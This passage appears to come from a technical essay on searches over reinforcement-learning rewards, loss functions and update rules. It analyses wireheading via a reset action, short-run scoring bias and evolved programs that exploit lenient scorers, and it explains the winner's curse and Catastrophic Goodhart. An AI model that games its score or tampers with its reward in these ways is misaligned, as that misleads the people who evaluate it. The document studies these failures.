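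Three seeds are very few for this kind of comparison. In *RLDiscover*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) used a language model to evolve reinforcement learning algorithms, one of which earned returns of 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9 on three seeds of the same task. When Eimer and colleagues tuned an algorithm on Acrobot, the best settings did more than four times worse on new seeds. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) calls it overtuning when aggressive optimisation of noisy scores leads to a setting that performs worse on unseen data. In Metoyer's study, the second round of seeds changed which CMA-ES candidate won, but it could not have exposed the reward's weakness to a reset, because none of those runs contained one.

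### One press for the whole payment

MiniGrid agents have an action called "done", which normally does nothing in DoorKey. Metoyer changed it to set all four needs to zero, and the agent could use it any number of times without penalty. In the terms of *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), this is tampering with the reward function's input, because the agent changes the needs that the function uses but not the function itself.

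If the agent presses at the very start, it earns:

$$0.5^2 \times (0.554 + 0.632 + 0.966 + 0.406) = 0.25 \times 2.558 \approx 0.64$$

That is the most it can earn from its needs in the whole episode. The protocol's rule was to predict a collapse in learning if this number was positive. Metoyer then trained new agents from scratch on DoorKey with the CMA-ES reward, using 20 seeds with the reset and the same 20 without it:

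| Measure | Without reset | With reset |
|---|---|---|
| Mean learning-curve area | 0.829 | 0.136 |
| Seeds solved | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Reward from needs per episode | 0.592 | 0.637 |
| Share of steps spent pressing, last tenth of training | 0.004% | 7.9% |

Learning collapsed, as predicted. The agents did worse than those trained on the task reward alone, which had scored 0.286 on the same task. However, that comparison used different seeds, and Metoyer had not planned a statistical test for it.

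With the reset, the agents collected only 0.045 more per episode from their needs, and most of them gave up nearly all of the task reward. In the earlier study, Metoyer found that the median shortest solution to DoorKey took 17 steps. An agent that pressed once and then followed a route of that length would earn about 0.64 from the press and 0.98 from the task. The combined reward therefore favoured solving the task, but the learner failed to find this better policy.

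The reward's values may explain part of the failure. Once the agent uses the reset action, its needs for pickups, drops and toggles stay at zero for the rest of the episode, and it gets no extra reward for finding the key or opening the door. An untrained agent that picks among seven actions at random will reset about once every seven steps, usually before it has done anything useful. The searched reward helped in DoorKey because it rewarded the steps on the way to the goal, and the reset removed those rewards before they could guide the agent.

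It is less clear whether the agents learned to seek out the button. Under Metoyer's protocol, a result counted as "wireheading-like" (wireheading means interfering with one's own reward signal instead of doing the task) if the agents scored well below the task-only agents and pressed the button more than once per episode. They easily met the second condition, with a median of 46 to 48 presses per episode near the end of training. But failed episodes in DoorKey last up to 640 steps, and a random agent would press about 91 times in that many. By the end of training, the agents pressed on 7.9% of steps, below the 14.3% expected by chance, although the rate had risen above chance earlier. Their actions were also still fairly random. Metoyer acknowledges that the press count was a weak measure and relies on the drop in learning instead.

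### A flaw that the outer loop never met

The CMA-ES reward's outer score was legitimate, and learners exploited the reward only after the search. Agents could not use the reset action during the search, so the outer loop did not select for rewards that were robust to it.

The same outer loop would probably have rejected this reward if the reset had been available. Replacing its DoorKey result with the 0.136 from the reset test lowers its average over the two training tasks from 0.593 to about 0.24, even if the UnlockPickup result is unchanged. It is unknown whether the search would have found anything better. Positive weights on pickups and toggles went with higher scores, but positive weights also make a reset earn reward. The random-search reward has a slightly negative weight on drops, but its weights add up to 0.70, so a press at the start would earn about 0.175. Metoyer did not test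 that reward with the reset.

The hand-designed satiation reward had already failed in the same way, so the search did not create the weakness either. That reward has three needs, for exploring, grasping and opening, and a ceiling of 0.75 per episode. In the earlier study, agents trained with it solved DoorKey on 71 of 80 seeds without a reset action and on 2 of 80 with one. On an easier version of KeyCorridor, the count fell from 20 of 20 to 0 of 20. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each task and found that a policy that solved the task always earned more than any policy that didn't.

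Metoyer offers another explanation for that failure, which might also explain why agents did worse than with no extra reward. PPO scores each action by how much better or worse it turned out than expected, and in most of these experiments it rescaled those differences within each batch of experience. Frequent rewards for pressing may determine the scale, so that occasionally reaching the goal has little influence on the policy. Metoyer has not tested this explanation, and switching off the rescaling did not settle the question because, without it, even agents trained only on the task reward never learned DoorKey.

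Both studies are by a single author and used small grid worlds with nearly the same PPO settings. The second is therefore only a partial replication of the first. The searched reward was tested against the reset action on one task. A different learning algorithm, or one pushed harder to settle on a definite policy, might have learned to press once and then go to the goal.

In the earlier study, agents with the satiation reward on DoorKey solved 1 of 20 seeds when pressing reset carried no penalty, 3 of 20 with a penalty of 0.01 per press, and all 20 with a penalty of 0.1. At 0.1, they solved the task more slowly than agents with no reset action. Metoyer had predicted that they would keep pressing at that penalty and solve only three seeds. Seven of the 20 agents still pressed at least once per episode on average, but they also reached the goal. Metoyer tested the searched reward only without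 a penalty for pressing.

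## Learned loss functions and update rules scored on shortened runs

Metoyer's outer loop changed the reward and left the training algorithm alone. Other searches change the formula by which the learner corrects itself. Correcting a neural network takes a loss function and an update rule, or optimiser, which changes the network's weights to reduce the loss. The simplest update rule is gradient descent:

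$$w \leftarrow w - \alpha g$$

Here $w$ is a weight, $g$ is the gradient (how fast the loss rises as the weight increases) and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the correction. An outer loop can search for a replacement loss function or update rule.

Scoring each candidate loss function requires a training run. According to *Meta-Learning Adaptive Loss Functions* (2023), an evolutionary search for a loss function typically tries 25 to 100 candidates in each of 25 to 100 rounds, which comes to between 625 and 10,000 runs. Full training can take millions of steps, so these searches often stop each run after 1,000 steps or fewer. Shortened runs are the main evaluation shortcut in this field, and they favour loss functions that do well early in training but often poorly at the end.

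### Three ways to write the formula

An update rule can be a neural network. In *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*, Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2018) used a small one with about 1,000 weights. For each weight in the network being trained, it takes in the weight's value, its gradient, running averages of past gradients and the step number, and returns a change to that weight. They wanted it to train small image classifiers for 10,000 steps, and scored it by the classifier's average loss during training.

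A learned update rule can also be a symbolic formula, built from operations such as addition and logarithms. Searching for one directly takes a lot of compute. The search that produced Lion, a symbolic update rule, evaluated 30,000 functions for a single seed. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) used less compute by evolving formulas to imitate a neural network that had already learned an update rule. They scored each formula by how closely its outputs matched the network's, so a formula could score well without training a good agent.

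Finally, a language model can write the formula as a program. In the same study, OpenAI's o3-mini received a hand-written rule with its score and proposed replacements. The outer score for each proposal was the return of an agent trained with it. In one exchange that Goldie and colleagues print, the hand-written rule scored 0.970. The model's first proposal crashed, a corrected version scored 0.975, and the next idea scored 0.941.

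### Why a short run favours small corrections

Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, use the learning rate to explain why short runs mislead a search. The loss can be pictured as a long valley with steep sides and a gently sloping floor. Each training step uses only a small sample of the data, so the gradients are noisy. At a high learning rate, the parameters move quickly along the floor but bounce between the sides, which keeps the loss high. Lowering the rate stops the bouncing, and the loss drops at once. It also slows progress along the floor, but a short run ends before the slower progress outweighs that initial drop.

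Their model, the noisy quadratic, makes this exact. Let $h$ be the steepness of a direction, $\sigma$ the size of the noise and $A$ the expected squared distance from the minimum. Under gradient descent, each step changes $A$ as follows:

$$A_{t+1} = (1-\alpha h)^2 A_t + (\alpha h\sigma)^2$$

The first term is progress towards the minimum, and the second is new error from noise. The direction adds $\tfrac{1}{2}hA$ to the loss, plus a constant that doesn't depend on the learning rate.

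An invented example with two directions shows the conflict. The steep direction has $h = 1$ and starts at a distance of 1 from the minimum. The shallow one has $h = 0.01$ and starts at a distance of 10. Both have $\sigma = 1$, and each contributes 0.5 to the starting loss of 1. One learner uses a learning rate of 0.2, which is close to the best constant rate for a ten-step run, and the other uses a rate of 1. After 200 steps, both switch to 0.05 for 60 more steps.

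| Point in training | Rate 0.2: steep + shallow = loss | Rate 1: steep + shallow = loss |
|---|---|---|
| After 10 steps | 0.061 + 0.480 = 0.541 | 0.500 + 0.409 = 0.909 |
| After 200 steps | 0.056 + 0.224 = 0.280 | 0.500 + 0.009 = 0.509 |
| After 60 more steps at 0.05 | 0.013 + 0.211 = 0.224 | 0.014 + 0.008 = 0.022 |

A search that scored these learners after ten steps, or even after 200, would choose the rate of 0.2, but the learner with a rate of 1 finishes with a tenth of the loss. While its rate stays high, noise holds the steep part of its loss at 0.5, but it covers nearly all of the distance in the shallow direction. Once the rate drops, the steep part disappears within a few dozen steps. The learner with a rate of 0.2 can't make up the shallow distance in that time.

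The effect requires both noise and a loss that is steeper in some directions than in others. Wu and colleagues show that if either is missing, choosing the best learning rate for the next step is also best for the whole run. In a 1,000-dimensional problem with both, run for 250 steps, choosing each step greedily gave a final loss of 63.86, compared with 42.19 for the best constant settings and 4.25 for a schedule optimised for the full run.

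Wu and colleagues found the same thing with a real network. They tuned how quickly the learning rate should fall while a small network learned to recognise handwritten digits, scoring the network after 100, 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 steps. They then used each resulting schedule to train networks for 20,000 steps. The schedule chosen at 100 steps left a training loss more than a thousand times higher than the one chosen at 20,000. The difference in classification errors was less drastic, but the network trained with the 100-step schedule was still badly undertrained.

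Two details of the study matter for any outer loop. In some early experiments, a weak search got stuck on learning rates that happened to work well. Wu and colleagues warn against relying on this, because a better search would then produce worse training. The search also exploited the simplified model, the noisy quadratic, even when scored on long runs. It found schedules that let the loss grow very large before bringing it down, so Wu and colleagues had to cap the learning rate. The learner could always recover because a quadratic has the same curvature everywhere, but they expected such schedules to be unstable on realistic problems.

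### Truncated training

A search can also keep the full run and shorten only the calculation that assigns credit. Many searches improve an update rule by working out how a small change to it would alter the loss. Doing this exactly means tracing the change through every training step, so researchers often cut the run into windows and trace each change only to the end of its window. An early correction that lowers the loss only 1,000 steps later, after its window has ended, gets no credit.

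Metz and colleagues tested this with Adam, a standard hand-designed optimiser, on handwritten digits. They started Adam's learning rate at 0.001, close to the best value, and let an outer loop adjust it over runs of 10,000 steps. With short windows, the outer loop lowered the rate, away from the best value, and the loss got worse. The total credit calculated within those windows pointed in the opposite direction to the true effect. With windows of 1,000 or 10,000 steps, the outer loop raised the rate and the loss fell.

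The calculation multiplies together one factor for every step, so over longer windows the product grows exponentially if those factors are even slightly greater than 1. A factor of 1.01 over 10,000 steps gives about $10^{43}$, more than a standard 32-bit floating-point number can hold. The score also becomes erratic, because a tiny change to the update rule can completely change where training ends up.

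Metz and colleagues smoothed the score by averaging it over slightly altered versions of the rule. They combined two estimates of how changing the rule affects the score, giving more weight to the less noisy one, and lengthened the windows from 50 to 10,000 steps as the search went on. When they fixed the windows at 10 or 100 steps, the search converged poorly, and at 1,000 steps the results varied widely between seeds.

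The choice of data for the score also mattered. An update rule scored on the classifier's training images reduced the training loss faster than tuned standard optimisers but did poorly on new images. A rule scored on separate validation images reached a lower loss on new images than the standard optimisers did. A longer run would not have corrected the first rule's poor performance on new images, because its score measured only the loss on training images.

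Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2020), in *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute*, scaled the method up to around 6,000 training tasks. They first scored rules over 240 to 360 steps, then lengthened the runs once progress stalled. Among rules that had looked equally good, some improved more than others in the longer runs. The researchers could not explain why, so they carried several rules forward instead of only the best. This is direct evidence that the short-run score missed something important about long runs.

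Some later work changes when the outer loop measures the loss. *VeLO* (2022), a large learned optimiser, was scored on the loss at the end of training instead of the average, which led it to train models to lower losses. A model's loss under VeLO may level off partway through a run or, in extreme cases, rise. A search that dropped candidates after a short trial could reject such a rule, much as backtracking removed the stumbling cheetahs.

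Another proposed remedy is to adjust the loss function during training to suit each stage, as *Meta-Learning Adaptive Loss Functions* and *Meta-Learning Loss Functions for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) both do. This avoids choosing one loss function based on early training, but it may not remove the bias. When Wu and colleagues adjusted the learning rate during training by looking five steps ahead, the rate quickly fell to very small values and progress slowed. A learned loss function could have the same effect, because under gradient descent halving the loss is equivalent to halving the learning rate.

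Truncation can also help. *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling* (2026) analyses how errors arise when a search traces effects through an iterative calculation, and finds that leaving out the early iterations reduces these errors. In Metz's experiment, the harm came from cutting off later consequences.

### When the score is undefined

Update rules are especially prone to numerical failure, because one bad correction can make a network's weights so large that every later calculation overflows. Some of the tuned cheetahs in MuJoCo also ended in numerical failure. The result is often an undefined value, or NaN ("not a number"). An outer loop cannot rank a NaN, so someone has to choose what score to give it, and that choice becomes part of the scoring rule.

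Two invented cases show how scoring failed runs can go wrong. Suppose an outer loop tests each update rule on ten seeds and averages only the runs that finish. Rule A earns a return of 60 on every seed. Rule B earns 80 on four seeds and fails on six. Rule B wins, 80 to 60, because the average leaves out its failures. Now suppose the outer loop scores by loss and caps every loss at 10. Rule C has a loss of 3 on all ten seeds, while rule D has a loss of 1 on nine and diverges on the tenth. Rule D wins with an average of 1.9, despite failing on one seed in ten. Counting any failed run as the worst possible result would prevent the first error. Whether the second result is an error depends on how much the designer minds an occasional failure.

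The documented cases are milder. Two of the symbolic update rules that Goldie and colleagues evolved produced NaN returns in environments outside the search. The researchers report this and leave those rules out of the relevant plots, so the plots alone give too favourable an impression of symbolic rules. The omission came after the search and did not affect which rules it selected.

The last step of one program written by o3-mini replaces any undefined weight correction with zero and any infinite one with plus or minus 10 million. A correction of zero leaves the weight unchanged and lets training continue, which could hide a fault from an outer loop that checks only for crashes. Corrections as large as 10 million would wreck most networks. Neither replacement gave the program a visible advantage, since it trained agents very badly.

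In 2020, Metz and colleagues clipped the outer loop's adjustments to its update rule; without clipping, the search learned nothing. They also rescaled each task's loss, using its starting value and the best loss a standard optimiser had reached, so that tasks with naturally large losses would not dominate the average.

### Update rules outside the environments that shaped them

Goldie and colleagues compared ways of finding reinforcement learning algorithms. Most of their searches used either Ant, a simulated four-legged robot in Brax, or four small arcade games from the MinAtar collection. They then tested the best algorithms found on Ant on MinAtar, and vice versa, as well as on further tasks, including other Brax robots, CartPole and a survival game called Craftax. Each result combines 16 training seeds.

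The comparison covered three main kinds of formula:

- LPO replaces the part of PPO that discourages large changes to the policy. The language model's versions did worse than the neural networks in the environments used for the search, but best of all outside them. They were close relatives of PPO, which already works on many tasks.
- A basic update rule used only a weight's value, its gradient and running averages of past gradients. Here the language model did best both inside and outside the search environments. The neural network failed to learn on Ant at all.
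- OPEN is an update rule with extra inputs, such as how far training has progressed and how active each neuron is. The language model and the symbolic search both failed badly on the simpler version, apparently because there were too many inputs. On a version with memory, the neural network did well in the search environments, but the language model's rule did better elsewhere.

Goldie and colleagues describe that last neural network as "performant but overfit". Short runs probably aren't the cause, because OPEN operates over the whole course of training. Some of the language model's advantage may also come from tuning. Its update rules use a learning rate that the researchers tuned separately for every environment, including the test environments, while OPEN has to work without one. The best program in this comparison was also very similar to Adam, its starting point, so the result is better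 evidence for Adam than for the search. Because of the cost, the researchers ran each search with only one seed, so a repeat could change the order.

A learned rule can perform worse outside the search environments for two reasons. It may be overfitted, meaning that it depends on genuine features of those environments that others lack, such as short episodes or frequent rewards, though the agents it trains still do the original tasks properly. Or it may exploit a flaw, meaning that its agents score well in the search environments without doing the task, for example by using an error in how the simulator handles contact. Synthetic environments that could train only agents with particular settings were overfitted, because those agents did balance the pole.

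Returns alone cannot distinguish overfitting from exploiting a flaw in the simulator. Goldie and colleagues report no flaw in their environments, so overfitting is the more natural explanation of OPEN's results, but their comparison was not designed to look for one. Good returns in other environments would not rule out exploitation either. Ant, Hopper, Walker and Humanoid all run in Brax, so a rule that taught agents to use an error in that engine might transfer to all four.

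### A searched reward for imitation

Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, searched over reward-assignment functions for adversarial imitation learning, in which an agent learns from recordings of an expert. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the agent's behaviour from the expert's. For each state-action pair, it outputs a number, $\ell$, which estimates the logarithm of the ratio of how often the pair occurs in the expert's behaviour to how often it occurs in the agent's. The reward-assignment function turns $\ell$ into the agent's reward.

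Researchers had previously derived these functions from theory. Chirra and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, combine and modify them over ten generations. The best function it found, which they call DAIL, is:

$$r(\ell) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{sigmoid}(\ell)\,[\tanh(\ell) + 1]$$

Its values differ from those of two established methods, GAIL and AIRL:

| Method | $\ell = -2$ | $\ell = -1$ | $\ell = 0$ | $\ell = 2$ |
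|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL | -2 | -1 | 0 | 2 |
| GAIL | 0.127 | 0.313 | 0.693 | 2.127 |
| DAIL | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.250 | 0.865 |

Almost random behaviour typically had values of $\ell$ near -2. GAIL still gives a noticeable reward there, while DAIL gives almost none. Chirra and colleagues think this makes DAIL's signal less noisy. Two simpler S-shaped functions that give more reward in that region did worse.

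They wanted the outer score to measure directly how well the trained agent imitated the expert, so they chose the Wasserstein distance between the agent's states and actions and the expert's. This distance measures how far one set of points would have to move to match the other. Earlier work had found it robust and sensitive for this kind of comparison, and using it left the game's own score available as a second measure. In the MinAtar game Space Invaders, where the search took place, DAIL reduced the distance by 20% compared with GAIL and raised the return by 12.5%.

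The search could use full training runs because Space Invaders is quick to simulate. Sixteen agents could complete their training in 53 seconds on two graphics processors, and the search evaluated all 200 candidates in about three hours. Using such a fast environment avoids short-horizon bias, but it means choosing the formula on a single simple game.

DAIL nevertheless transferred fairly well. On two other MinAtar games, it beat the established functions on every overall measure. On five Brax tasks, it beat them on most measures, although its median was slightly below AIRL's. It also beat GAIL on Space Invaders when the agents used a different learning algorithm. It did so less consistently when Chirra and colleagues changed how they trained the discriminator, beating GAIL in three of five variants. A separate search in Breakout found the same formula multiplied by two, so DAIL is probably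 not specific to Space Invaders.

Some of the returns are hard to interpret. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is the expert, DAIL's agents scored 1.65 on Hopper. Agents trained with several other functions also scored about 1.5 or more, so the searched formula is not the only cause. The expert may have been mediocre, but a perfect imitator of it would still score 1, and the return does not show how the agents did better.

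The MinAtar results may also reflect how long agents survived. Episodes there vary in length, and Chirra and colleagues suggest that AIRL did poorly because its mostly negative rewards encouraged agents to end the game early. DAIL's reward is never negative, so it encourages agents to stay alive, which can raise the score in an arcade game without closer imitation. Survival cannot be the whole explanation, because GAIL's reward is never negative either and DAIL still beat it. DAIL also kept most of its advantage on Brax, where every episode lasted 1,000 steps and agents could not benefit from surviving longer. Fixing the length of the MinAtar episodes would be a more direct test, but Chirra and colleagues found that this significantly reduced performance, so they let the lengths vary.

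## Why a search over objectives finds exploits

A search over objectives trains far more learners than an ordinary project and keeps only the best. That alone makes a rare exploit more likely to turn up, whatever the search varies. Changing the objective can also lead learners towards a flaw or build details of the scoring into the objective. The reported cases support some of these explanations much better than others.

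### Many runs and one large payoff

Suppose one trained policy in 1,000 comes across an exploit. The chance that at least one of $n$ independent runs does so is:

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^n$$

A researcher who trains five policies has a 0.5% chance of meeting the exploit. Each of Metoyer's two searches trained 720 policies before re-scoring the finalists, which gives a 51% chance. The smaller searches in *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* trained between 28 and 56 policies, which gives a chance of roughly 3% to 5%.

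To be selected, an exploit must also lift its candidate's average score above every rival's. Suppose honest runs score 5,000, an exploit scores 50,000 and the outer loop averages three seeds per candidate. One exploiting seed lifts its candidate's average to 20,000, far above any honest rival. Adding seeds dilutes the exploit only slowly. A candidate with one exploiting seed still beats an honest rival that averages 6,000 unless the average covers at least 45 seeds. So if a search uses its 720 runs to test 240 candidates, an exploit decides the winner about half the time, even though 99.9% of runs are honest.

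This depends on how much a single run can score. Metoyer's outer score averaged six runs, each between 0 and 1, so one run could move it by at most a sixth. An exploit would have had to work on several seeds to win the search.

The best evidence on trials and payoffs comes from a search over programs, with no inner learner. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony et al., 2026) examined 600 runs in which a language model evolved programs for five tasks, with 40 runs of each of three search methods per task. One task was to schedule 300 database transactions as efficiently as possible, but the scorer accepted programs that scheduled only three of them. Such a program was the best result in 3 of the 120 runs on that task. If every run was equally likely to end that way, a researcher who ran the search once had a 2.5% chance of getting such a program, and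 one who kept the best of 40 runs had a 64% chance.

The best program evolved with one method appeared to beat the best of a large sample of independently written programs by a factor of 5.06. When Oved and colleagues counted only programs that scheduled every transaction, the factor fell to 1.02, so almost all of the apparent advantage had come from the exploit.

How often exploits appeared depended heavily on the scorer. On a task about serving language models, the scorer would accept a server that answered only 2% of requests, and in 22 of 120 runs the best program failed a separate check on how many requests it answered. On two geometry tasks, the scorers checked that each answer was valid, and none of the 240 runs ended in an exploit. The language model may matter too. When Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced GPT-5 mini, none of 118 winning schedules skipped transactions. If Gemini's schedules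 skipped transactions at GPT-5 mini's rate, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing none.

These calculations explain why a search ends with an exploiting policy, but they do not show that the selected objective caused the exploit. In the example with 240 candidates, the winning objective was selected only because one of its learners happened to find the exploit. New learners trained on it would average 5,045, because one in 1,000 would still find the exploit. A researcher who trained 720 learners on the task's own reward and kept the best would have the same 51% chance of ending up with an exploiting policy.

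### Rewards that lead a learner to the flaw

An objective contributes to an exploit if learners trained on it find the exploit more often. Suppose a flaw requires five particular actions in a row and the learner has seven to choose from at each step. A learner acting at random gets the sequence right on average once in $7^5$, or 16,807, attempts. If a candidate reward gives credit for each correct action, the learner can find the first by trial and error, keep it and look for the next. That takes about seven attempts per action, or 35 in all.

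Useful rewards work the same way. The reward found by Metoyer's search gave agents credit for steps towards a goal they rarely reached otherwise. An outer loop that looks for such rewards will also pick one that gives credit for steps towards exploiting a flaw, if exploiting it raises the outer score. Potential-based shaping does not prevent this, because it leaves the best policy unchanged. If the best policy under the task's reward is an exploit, it remains the best, and shaping may help learners reach it sooner.

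Selection can make a property that is rare among candidate rewards common among the winners. Suppose 1% of candidates steer learners toward an exploit so strongly that 30% of training runs find it, while only 0.1% of runs find it under the other candidates. If each candidate is trained with three seeds, a steering reward has a 66% chance of producing at least one exploiting run, and an ordinary reward has a 0.3% chance. Steering rewards therefore make up 69% of the candidates with an exploiting run, although they are only 1% of all candidates.

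There is some evidence that changing the reward can greatly change what a learner does. Faust and colleagues compared searching over a reward's weights with searching over the learning algorithm's settings. Within a limited training budget, the reward search produced more high-scoring runs and a higher best score. On the simulated humanoid, their hardest task, it improved on tuning the settings by 489%. These results don't show that changing the reward leads learners towards flaws in particular.

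A search over rewards could plausibly find exploits by steering learners toward them, but there is little direct evidence of this. None of the reported reward searches clearly selected a reward because it led learners to a physics-engine error. The NetHack agents that made themselves hallucinate come closer, because their reward may have led them to a flaw that other agents had missed, but no search had selected that reward. The route to an exploit also matters, since the rolling cheetah had to stumble before it could roll. A reward for tumbling might have made that step easier, but nobody has tried this.

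### What a single score leaves out

The outer loop usually receives one number per candidate. If a learner that runs well and one that gains speed from a contact error have the same score, the outer loop treats them the same way. Exploits can therefore spread even when the search has no built-in bias toward them.

In the worst run that Oved and colleagues found on the scheduling task, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had the score that exploit produces. The search method repeatedly selected high-scoring programs for the language model to edit, so one faulty program became the starting point for many more.

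Population-based training could spread an exploit just as fast. Suppose that in a population of 40, copies of the best eight agents replace the worst eight each round, with one copy per agent. If one agent has a reliable exploit with an unbeatable score, two agents have it after one round, four after two, and eight after three. The exploit then spreads to eight more agents each round and fills the population after seven rounds in total. At the cheetah search's five trials per round, that takes 35 of the 300 trials. In the real search, when Zhang and colleagues tuned the planner, only a few agents learned to roll, so either they discovered the gait late or the copies did not always keep it.

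Selection also passes information about the evaluation into the objective. Choosing the best of $N$ fixed candidates conveys at most $\log_2 N$ bits, or about 7 bits for 120 candidates. Recording whether the exit is on the left or right in each of ten test mazes takes 10 bits, so a random search would need around 1,000 candidates to match all ten. A search that learns from earlier scores can gain much more information, because the full ranking of ten candidates conveys up to 22 bits and the search can use a new ranking in every generation.

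The objective must also be able to express what the search has learned. Metoyer's twelve numbers set the value of events such as picking up an object, and no setting of them could encode "turn left in the third maze". A neural network that takes an agent's whole history as input can express far more. For example, Zheng and colleagues trained one that learned the schedule on which two objects swapped values.

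Evidence from ordinary machine learning is mixed on whether adaptive searches fit the evaluation more closely. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* describes a comparison by Schröder and colleagues on 64 datasets. Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier scores to choose the next settings, had a larger gap between its scores during the search and its scores on new data than random search did, but it still did slightly better on the new data. An earlier study of 17 datasets, by Fabris and Freitas, found no significant link between the number of search steps and this gap. Both studies concern settings, which can usually store less detail about a test than a reward network can.

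### How far luck inflates the best score

Even without an exploit, the best score in a noisy search is usually too high. Suppose $n$ candidates are equally good, with true score $\mu$, and that each measurement adds independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Candidate $i$ then scores $\mu + \sigma Z_i$, where $Z_i$ is a draw from the standard normal distribution. The probability that all $n$ draws fall below $x$ is $\Phi(x)^n$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a single draw does. If $\varphi$ is the standard normal density, the expected value of the largest draw is:

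$$m_n = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\, n\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

The winner's measured score therefore exceeds its true score by $m_n\sigma$ on average. A new measurement has an average error of zero, so re-scoring the winner lowers its score by $m_n\sigma$ on average.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied the same effect in business decisions. In their example, quoted on the web page *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero, and the best-looking one appears to be worth 0.85 standard deviations more than it is. For larger numbers, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives a convenient formula:

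$$m_n \approx (0.2069\,\ln(\ln n) + 0.942)^4$$

For 120 candidates the result is about 2.6 standard deviations. It grows slowly after that, reaching 3.2 for 1,000 candidates.

Real candidates differ in quality, which reduces the problem. If their true scores are also normally distributed, with standard deviation $\tau$, the winner's expected excess is:

$$m_n\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}}$$

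When $\tau$ equals $\sigma$, the best of 120 candidates scores 3.6$\sigma$ above the average candidate. Half of that lead is luck and half is true improvement, so the search has still found a better candidate.

The size of the effect is consistent with the drop in Metoyer's search, where the CMA-ES finalists scored 0.10 to 0.18 lower on fresh seeds. In the final evaluation of the selected reward, the standard deviation between seeds was 0.058 on one training task and 0.187 on the other. A score averaged over both tasks, with three seeds on each, would then have a standard deviation of about 0.057, and the best score among 120 equally good candidates would be about 0.15 above their true average. This is only a rough check, because the candidates were far from equally good and many shared the same seeds.

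An inflated score does no harm if the search still chooses the right candidate. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* separates the inflation from the loss when a search replaces a better choice with a worse one. Among tuning runs in which some setting improved noticeably on the first one tried, about 60% had no such loss, while in about 10% the chosen setting was worse than the first. In reinforcement learning, three seeds are a weak basis for choosing settings. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) simulated 10,000 experiments that chose settings on two of six environments. Their conclusions varied even when each experiment used 100 seeds to choose, and varied more with three.

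Unlike a rare accident, a repeatable exploit keeps raising the average score on fresh seeds. Suppose a candidate scored 20,000 because one of its three learners found the exploit. If that was a one-in-1,000 accident, many new learners would average 5,045. If the reward steers 30% of learners to the exploit, they would average 18,500. In the second case, the candidate is a robust improvement as measured by the outer score.

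Some reported exploits survived retraining or rerunning. When Zhang and colleagues retrained simulated cheetahs with the selected settings, some runs ended in the same overflow. Oved and colleagues found programs for planning data transfers that supplied their own description of the network, which made the transfers look cheaper than they were. Running these programs again reproduced the same score exactly, and only a comparison with the real network revealed that it was false.

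### When errors have heavy tails

The winner's curse calculation assumes that very large errors are extremely rare. An exploit breaks that assumption. Suppose true quality and measurement error both follow the standard normal distribution, with 0 as the average quality. Now add a flaw that one run in 1,000 finds. A learner that finds it scores 100, but its true quality is 0. With one run per candidate, the expected true quality of the winner is:

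| Candidates tried | Without the flaw | With the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 120 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

Without the flaw, a longer search always helps a little. The flaw makes the winner's quality peak at somewhat more than 100 candidates and then fall, because a longer search becomes almost certain to include a run that exploits it. By 10,000 candidates, the winner is no better on average than a candidate picked at random.

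Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, named after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Most of the paper concerns language models trained on learned rewards, but one part treats optimisation as selection, which is closer to what an outer loop does. The measured score is $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ is an error independent of it. Selection keeps only outcomes with $U \ge t$, and the result describes how $V$ changes as $t$ rises.

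The answer depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly larger errors become rarer. A heavy-tailed distribution has a tail that shrinks more slowly than any exponential. If the error is heavy-tailed, and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of the true value, then, under a mild regularity condition:

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} E[V \mid X + V \ge t] = E[V]$$

Selecting only the very highest scores then yields no more true value, on average, than picking at random. If the error's tail is light enough, as with normal noise, and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value instead grows without bound as selection gets stronger.

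*When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the earlier post that the paper builds on, explains the difference. With normal distributions, values become much rarer with each further standard deviation above the mean. Among draws at least four standard deviations above it, fewer than 1% reach five. A very high total is therefore most likely to come from a moderately high value plus a moderately high error. With heavy tails, it is more likely to come from one enormous term and one ordinary one. If the error has the heavier tail, it will usually be the enormous term.

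The flaw in the table is not strictly heavy-tailed, because its score cannot exceed 100. The outputs of real reward models also have limits, so Kwa and colleagues call an error effectively heavy-tailed if it can become large enough and follows a heavy-tailed distribution over its range.

The weakest assumption in this analysis is that error is independent of true value. One reader of the post objected that a measure usually fails because it behaves differently in unfamiliar situations, not because of random noise. Kwa and colleagues agree that the assumption probably fails in practice, and they give an example in which this matters. True value is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Candidates whose true value is within one standard deviation of average have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2, and the others have no error. The errors are light-tailed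 and average zero for every candidate, yet strong selection brings the expected true value back to zero, because the highest scores come from ordinary candidates with large errors. An outer score could have this pattern if a simulator modeled good runners accurately and tumbling ones badly.

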